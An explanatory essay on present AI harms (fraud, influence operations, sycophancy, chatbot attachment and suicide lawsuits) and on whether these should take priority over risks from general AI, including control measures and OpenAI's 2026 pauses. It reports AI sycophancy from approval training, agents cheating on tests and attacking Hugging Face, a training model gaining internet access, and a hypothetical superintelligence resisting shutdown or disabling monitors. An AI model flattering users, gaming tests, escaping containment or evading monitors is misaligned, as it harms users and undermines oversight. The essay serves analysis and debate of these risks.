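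The figures also don't show that AI makes each fraud more costly. Average losses were about $145,000 in investment complaints that mention AI, compared with $118,500 in all investment complaints. In romance fraud, average losses were lower in complaints that mention AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall. The FBI didn't record AI involvement in its figures for 2023 and 2024, so they can't be used to find a trend. To estimate what AI adds, investigators would need to know how much the same criminals earned before and after they adopted it.

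### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. In this case, the company banned ChatGPT accounts from Russia promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Propagandists use AI for office work as well as for writing posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it polish their work reports. These requests gave OpenAI an unusually good view of how the operators worked. But operators sometimes use more than one AI model, according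 to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so one developer may see only part of a campaign.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political material, but that none of their attempts had given them "breakthrough capabilities". By November, it had high confidence that such groups had moved from testing language models to using them routinely.

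Help Net Security reports that Google found a contractor building a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through cloud phone farms, large collections of remotely controlled phones. Language models would make each new account scroll and browse like an ordinary person for a while before it posted propaganda. The contractor planned to sell the platform to its own government and foreign clients. A separate platform was meant to automate whole campaigns about regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. Under its instructions, models were to copy local slang, make deliberate typing errors, and add grain to pictures so that they looked like phone photographs.

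The 100,000 accounts were only planned, since the contractor was still building the platform. Even if the platform worked, the number of accounts would be a poor measure of its influence. If each account posted once a day and each post reached two real people, the posts would get 200,000 views a day, fewer than one popular video can get, and most viewers would scroll past. The large effects in persuasion experiments came from long conversations with people who had agreed to take part. Fake accounts that replied to individuals at length would come closer to those conditions than accounts that only posted slogans.

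Researchers can measure influence on opinion if they know who saw the posts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election by comparing the posts seen by about 1,500 Americans with their survey answers. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. That campaign predates modern chatbots, and a study of this size could miss a small effect that mattered in a close election.

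The OpenAI and Google reports contain no comparable measurement. They also can't show whether AI affected the US elections of November 2026. All three of OpenAI's reports came out before the vote, and of the two platforms Google described, one was unfinished and the second was aimed at other regions.

An influence campaign can do harm without changing anyone's opinion, for example by making a fringe view look popular or by wasting journalists' time. Google found that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had probably used cloned voices to make real journalists appear to say things they hadn't, which would wrong the journalists even if no viewer believed the videos.

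### How training on approval leads to flattery

A chatbot can mislead its users because of how its developer trained it, even when no fraudster or propagandist is using it to get something from them.

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55 times in 100. Over many thousands of comparisons, the training will favour flattery, even though nobody asked for it. This produces *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them against their interest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views, and sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer.

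On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and user trials had gone well before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

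People liked the update, which is why it did well in trials with users and also why it was harmful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined this in experiments with 1,604 people. Flattering answers about a quarrel left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated those answers more highly and trusted the model more. Because the answers were assigned at random, the results are evidence that flattery caused the change. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether any friendship ended.

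### Attachment, distress and the courts

Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, though the two groups may overlap. With 800 million weekly users, each group would be about 1.2 million people. These estimates don't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

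The largest controlled study of prolonged use has a similar limitation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Researchers could test cause better by asking a random half of heavy users to cut down and comparing them with the rest. Voice seemed better than text at first, though its advantage faded among heavy users.

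Several families have alleged in court that chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a harmful emotional relationship before his death. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 she and several other families agreed to settle with the company and Google, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the harm.

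In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused his death, and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed that month, four of them over suicides.

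Chat records can prove what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died by suicide, and some of it may be indefensible whatever its effect. Proving that the person would otherwise have lived is much harder, because suicide usually has several causes and a court can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. A correlation between chatbot use and suicide across a population can't settle an individual case either. But a developer doesn't need proof of causation to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child's suicidal thoughts.

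### Whether people can be patched

A common complaint about fraud and manipulation is that software can be repaired but people can't, which is partly true. A developer can send the same patch to a million computers, but people have to learn a lesson one by one, and many will forget it. Czybik and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether phishing training works. At their university, which trained staff regularly, generic phishing emails had a click rate of about 4%, while personalised ones fooled one person in ten. The generic rate had been between 5% and 7% in similar exercises in 2024. Training could explain the decline, but so could more people being on holiday.

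Much can be done about fraud without changing anyone's psychology. Weak procedures are vulnerabilities too, and an organisation can change a procedure in an afternoon. If a company requires staff to confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file, a perfect imitation of the chief executive's voice is not enough to redirect a payment. A family can do much the same by hanging up and calling the relative back. Because some people will still click on phishing links, Czybik and colleagues put most trust in technical limits on the damage, such as requiring a second proof of identity and giving each account access only to what it needs.

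Payment delays help because many frauds depend on rushing the victim. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. A delay is less useful against a romance scam that has lasted two months, because the victim will probably still trust the scammer when it ends. It also works less well once money has left the banking system, and about 74% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency. In such cases, someone may have to tell the victim that it is a scam. The FBI does this through Operation Level Up, which contacts people while they are being targeted by cryptocurrency investment scams. The FBI says the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

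Labels are a weaker defence, since the chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested was no less persuasive when it identified itself as an AI. Criminals also won't label their own messages, and Gressel and colleagues used a single instruction to make commercial models hide that they were AI. Invisible labels can still help investigators. Google used its SynthID watermark to identify some fake North Korean recruiters' photographs as AI-generated, though this didn't help people the recruiters had already fooled.

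With companion chatbots, the product is the easiest thing to change. Since January 2026, California has required companion services to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required services to issue a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when a user seemed dependent. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents as the rules approached. Disabling agents goes much further than a reminder and may hurt the most attached users, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest.

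OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update worked like a software patch, protecting users without requiring them to learn anything. This was possible because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model. No company has that control over a model that a swindler runs on his own computer, so defences against fraud have to work even when the chatbot can't be changed.

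## Whether present systems should come before hypothetical general ones

AI can do harm without being general, but it doesn't follow that this harm deserves more attention than the possible dangers of AGI. Some critics think it does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Stated in premises, the critics' argument is:

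1. Present systems are already doing harm that people can observe.
2. People can study this harm and reduce it now.
3. It may grow large before anyone builds a general system.
4. Attention, money and skilled staff are limited.
5. So present systems should come before hypothetical general ones.

Putting present systems first is more reasonably taken to mean that the next pound or hour is better spent on them than on hypothetical general ones. A rule that nobody should work on general systems until present harms stop would be absurd, because fraud will never stop.

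### Testing the premises

A harm that has been observed is certain to exist, but it may still be small. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of reported internet-crime losses in 2025, and nobody knows how much of that money criminals would have taken without AI. A government that considered only observed harm would also have ignored the danger of nuclear war between two nuclear powers, which has never happened. But people can test their fears about existing systems and discover they were wrong, which they can't do with systems that don't exist. For example, researchers tested the fear that AI would tailor political arguments to each voter, and found that using personal details added less than half a point of persuasion.

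The objection to starting with the risks people can reduce now is that safety research takes time, and developers who wait until they have a general system before studying how to control it may finish too late. Those who would put present systems first can reply that early research may be wasted because nobody knows how a general system will work, while today's agents already cheat on tests and can be studied. This is a good reply, but it makes present systems valuable partly as practice for general ones.

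Whether present harms will grow large before AGI depends on when AGI arrives. Some people think it arrived with GPT-6 Astra. If they are right, the time before AGI is over, but present systems are also general ones, so there is no need to choose which to put first. If they are wrong, harm may grow before AGI arrives, but patches, spam filters and payment delays may keep up with it.

Many experts are concerned that AI will soon cause harm through hacking and manipulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose, from 24 types of AI risk, the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and disinformation and influence ranked third, chosen by 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. Still, about three-quarters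 of the experts left each of these two risks out of their top three.

The premise that attention is limited holds for engineers, who can't spend the same hours on fraud filters and on controlling superintelligence. Public concern may work differently, because people who start to worry about one danger may also take the other more seriously.

### A small chance of a much larger loss

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may be false, because the premises leave out how much is at stake.

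In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government can fund one of two programmes. A hospital programme protects hospitals from AI-assisted attacks and will certainly save 1,000 lives. A control programme studies how to control general AI and slightly reduces the chance that such an AI kills all 8 billion people. The expected number of lives the control programme saves is

*p* × *r* × 8 billion

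where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without the programme and *r* is the share of that chance the programme removes. The table assumes that *r* is 1 in 10,000.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Expected lives saved by control programme | Programme that saves more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | Control |
| 0.1% | 800 | Hospitals |
| 0.001% | 8 | Hospitals |

The two programmes are equally good when *p* is 0.125%, or 1 in 800. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1% should still prefer the control programme, because the loss would be so large.

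But nobody knows whether *p* is above or below 1 in 800. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one said it was the belief that such risk is impossible, while another wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all".

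Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates risk as probability times consequence with a model that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time. If the average claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital can improve such an estimate by counting mistakes, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count, and Kasirzadeh warns that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. The value of *r* is just as hard to estimate. If the control programme removed only a millionth of the risk, it would save an expected 400 lives even with *p* at 5%, and the hospital programme would be better.

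Some people count everyone who would never be born as part of the loss from extinction, which makes the loss so large that even a minute chance of preventing it would justify trying. The same calculation would favour almost any project with an imaginable connection to extinction, which is a good reason to distrust it. But refusing to estimate the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that wants to save the most lives and still chooses the hospitals is acting as if the control programme reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 8 million.

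### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh thinks attacks on hospitals may be connected with the end of civilisation, whereas the calculation treats the two as unrelated. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover.

A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause. Her example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI, one smarter than humans, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over factories and computers to make more of them, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Each gain makes the next easier, and nothing outside the system is strong enough to stop it.

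Kasirzadeh ties this kind of catastrophe to AGI and superintelligence partly because a single system would have to reach most of the economy and overcome resistance everywhere. The usual argument also relies on two theses about advanced AI. One is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and the other is that very different goals give an AI reason to seek the same things, such as resources and its own survival. She also follows convention, since the best-known writers and companies discuss the danger in these terms. In a footnote, she accepts that an uncontrollable system with extreme abilities in one domain could fill the same role without affecting her argument.

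An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event causes a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, years of fake media and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, criminals have taken over household devices, and automation has caused mass unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack then starts the collapse by cutting off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and the earlier manipulation makes recovery much harder because people who no longer believe official information riot instead of cooperating. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

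Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most of those economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that disruption can become permanent.

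Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than society repairs it. The persuasion experiments are somewhat reassuring, since most of the effect of one conversation had faded after ten months, though a companion app or video feed can influence the same person every day. Hacking may do more lasting damage, because a stolen password works until somebody changes it and software that nobody updates stays vulnerable. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate such processes and look for signs that a society is near a dangerous threshold. Until they can do that, governments can't use her account to decide which present harms to tackle first.

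*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that present AI could worsen existential risks from other sources. This is easier to believe because AI would only have to make, for example, a nuclear crisis harder to manage, rather than bring down civilisation through its own accumulated effects.

Either account changes the comparison between the two programmes. If protecting hospitals also lowered the chance of civilisation's collapse by one in a million, and a collapse would kill everyone, the hospital programme would save another 8,000 expected lives. That figure is as speculative as the one for the control programme. Kasirzadeh asks researchers to give accumulating harms as much attention as the failures of a superintelligence, but she doesn't conclude that present systems should come first.

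### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics claim not only that attention is limited, but that talk of extinction draws it away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of this argument, in which such talk increases hype and investment, and these distract from real harm. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and this then led to more worry about existential risk. It takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract people when they oppose regulation and propose to regulate themselves.

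Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts individual readers. In three experiments in 2024, they divided 10,800 people, mostly Americans, into four groups. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

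In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did point to distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.051). The distraction argument requires a repeatable effect, but the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

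The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates what the experiments show when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all ten to two places at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. Researchers would have to follow budgets and staff over several years to find out.

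Even people who worry most about AGI may gain from talking about present harms. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action, and say concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Resilience or control

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience means limiting damage and recovering quickly, whatever the cause. They expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, and argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse.

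If a government allowed only two companies to run the most capable models, criminals could keep using slightly weaker models that anyone can download, while the volunteers who maintain old software would lose their best tool for finding flaws. A break-in at either company would also endanger everyone who relied on it.

People who think the main danger comes from general systems can reply that resilience requires someone to still be in charge of the recovery. A school can restore its computers after an attack because it has backups and the attacker eventually goes away. Bostrom's paperclip maker would have reason to destroy the backups and stay. Only control methods developed beforehand would help against such a system.

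Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. The median is a sensible basis for most planning, but someone who fears a 5% chance of disaster can accept it and still want protection against the worst cases, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will remain like past technologies. Yet its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway, because slowing down would leave defenders behind their adversaries.

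The essay also supports the priority argument less than it might seem to. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. The argument is mainly against drastic measures, and someone could accept it without wanting more spent on fraud.

Many measures are useful whichever side is right:

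| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against a general system |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate test machines from the internet | Would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face | Makes escape harder, though a more capable system may find a gap |
| Monitor agents and stop them quickly | Can end a break-in early | Works if the system can't hide its actions or disable the monitor |
| Patch faster and require a second proof of identity | Limits what criminals can reach | Limits what a runaway system can reach |
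| Let outsiders investigate incidents | Exposes bad tests and training | Gives early warning of dangerous habits |
| Delay suspicious payments | Gives fraud victims time to think | Little |
| Develop theories for controlling a superintelligence | Little | Possibly essential, if they fit the systems people build |

Someone who can't decide whether *p* is 5% or 0.001% can start with the first four measures. The dispute about priority is then mainly about the other two, and about how much to spend on the first four beyond what present harms alone would justify.

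OpenAI has adopted some of these measures since July. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape. The company says it has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast for a large organisation but slower than the PaperCut attacker's agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Someone also has to give the order, and in June OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity and advised against stopping the test.

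### Danger levels set by domain

OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether a model is AGI before restricting it. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets levels of ability in separate domains. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Hugging Face attack shows why safeguards during development matter, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

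Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A model with either ability and no others would meet this definition, so the level reflects the reasoning that a system can be dangerous without being general.

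OpenAI's response to Astra's cyber capabilities did not depend on whether the model was AGI. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. While this assessment was still preliminary, the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It later placed the model at Critical.

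Generality does matter in OpenAI's rules on loss of control. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for this risk. In the highest, a model outperforms the most expert people in most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can't be reliably monitored. That is close to some definitions of AGI. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself, but describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds for making decisions.

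The same document counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This standard suits an attack on a power grid but could miss fraud. AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came close to $1 billion but were spread over thousands of complaints, so the total could pass $1 billion without any single incident coming near it. Kasirzadeh warns that separate risk frameworks can let harm build up unnoticed, and fraud could be an example.

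### Why persuasion has no comparable level

OpenAI treats persuasion much less strictly than hacking. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, although Help Net Security still listed it there in August 2026. The company said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying, investigate misuse, and rely on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

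One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's decision was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and was a vaguer danger than, for example, help with a biological weapon.

Manipulation returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework* as one of four main risk categories, but without tiers. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. In October 2026 it revised the Model Spec to include human agency and honesty among five core values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it also acknowledged that its current models don't fully live up to the new version.

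OpenAI's case for monitoring is only partly convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues have tested thousands of people, and such tests let researchers measure before release how far a model moves volunteers' opinions or donations. Monitoring is better suited to finding out how many people talk to the model after release and what its users want it to argue for. A developer could combine testing with monitoring, for example by requiring closer monitoring of any model that clearly outperforms expert human persuaders in tests.

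Google DeepMind has added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm. This shows that a developer can treat manipulation as a separate dangerous ability, but the level protects people only if the company tests for that ability well and acts on the results.

Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it didn't think anyone understood the ability well enough. The company has since rewritten the policy, so this is weak evidence of its current position.

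### What the slowdowns of 2026 were for

Calls to slow the development of advanced AI grew in 2026, and OpenAI slowed some of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes this mainly to the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened, and to early evidence about Astra, which the company hadn't yet released. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.

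These reasons don't fit neatly on either side of the argument about which systems should come first. Astra was neither in public use nor a distant possibility, and its danger lay in one domain. The choice between present systems and hypothetical general ones leaves out the model a developer is about to finish, which a pause affects most directly.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI called its new measures part of a wider tightening of standards as models improve, not only a response to the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

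In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured part of the network. OpenAI responded with a broader halt, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. By November it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

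The early pause was too short to slow overall development much. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the security tasks that models can complete grows by about 7% in two weeks. The pause gave OpenAI time to repair its test systems, which is a good reason to pause even if AGI is decades away. Someone who fears a general system would want development to stay slower after those repairs, until researchers knew how to control the systems that came next.

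Slowing the next model also does little to reduce harm from models already in use. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, so a pause at OpenAI would not have stopped him. The schools he broke into needed to install PaperCut's patch.
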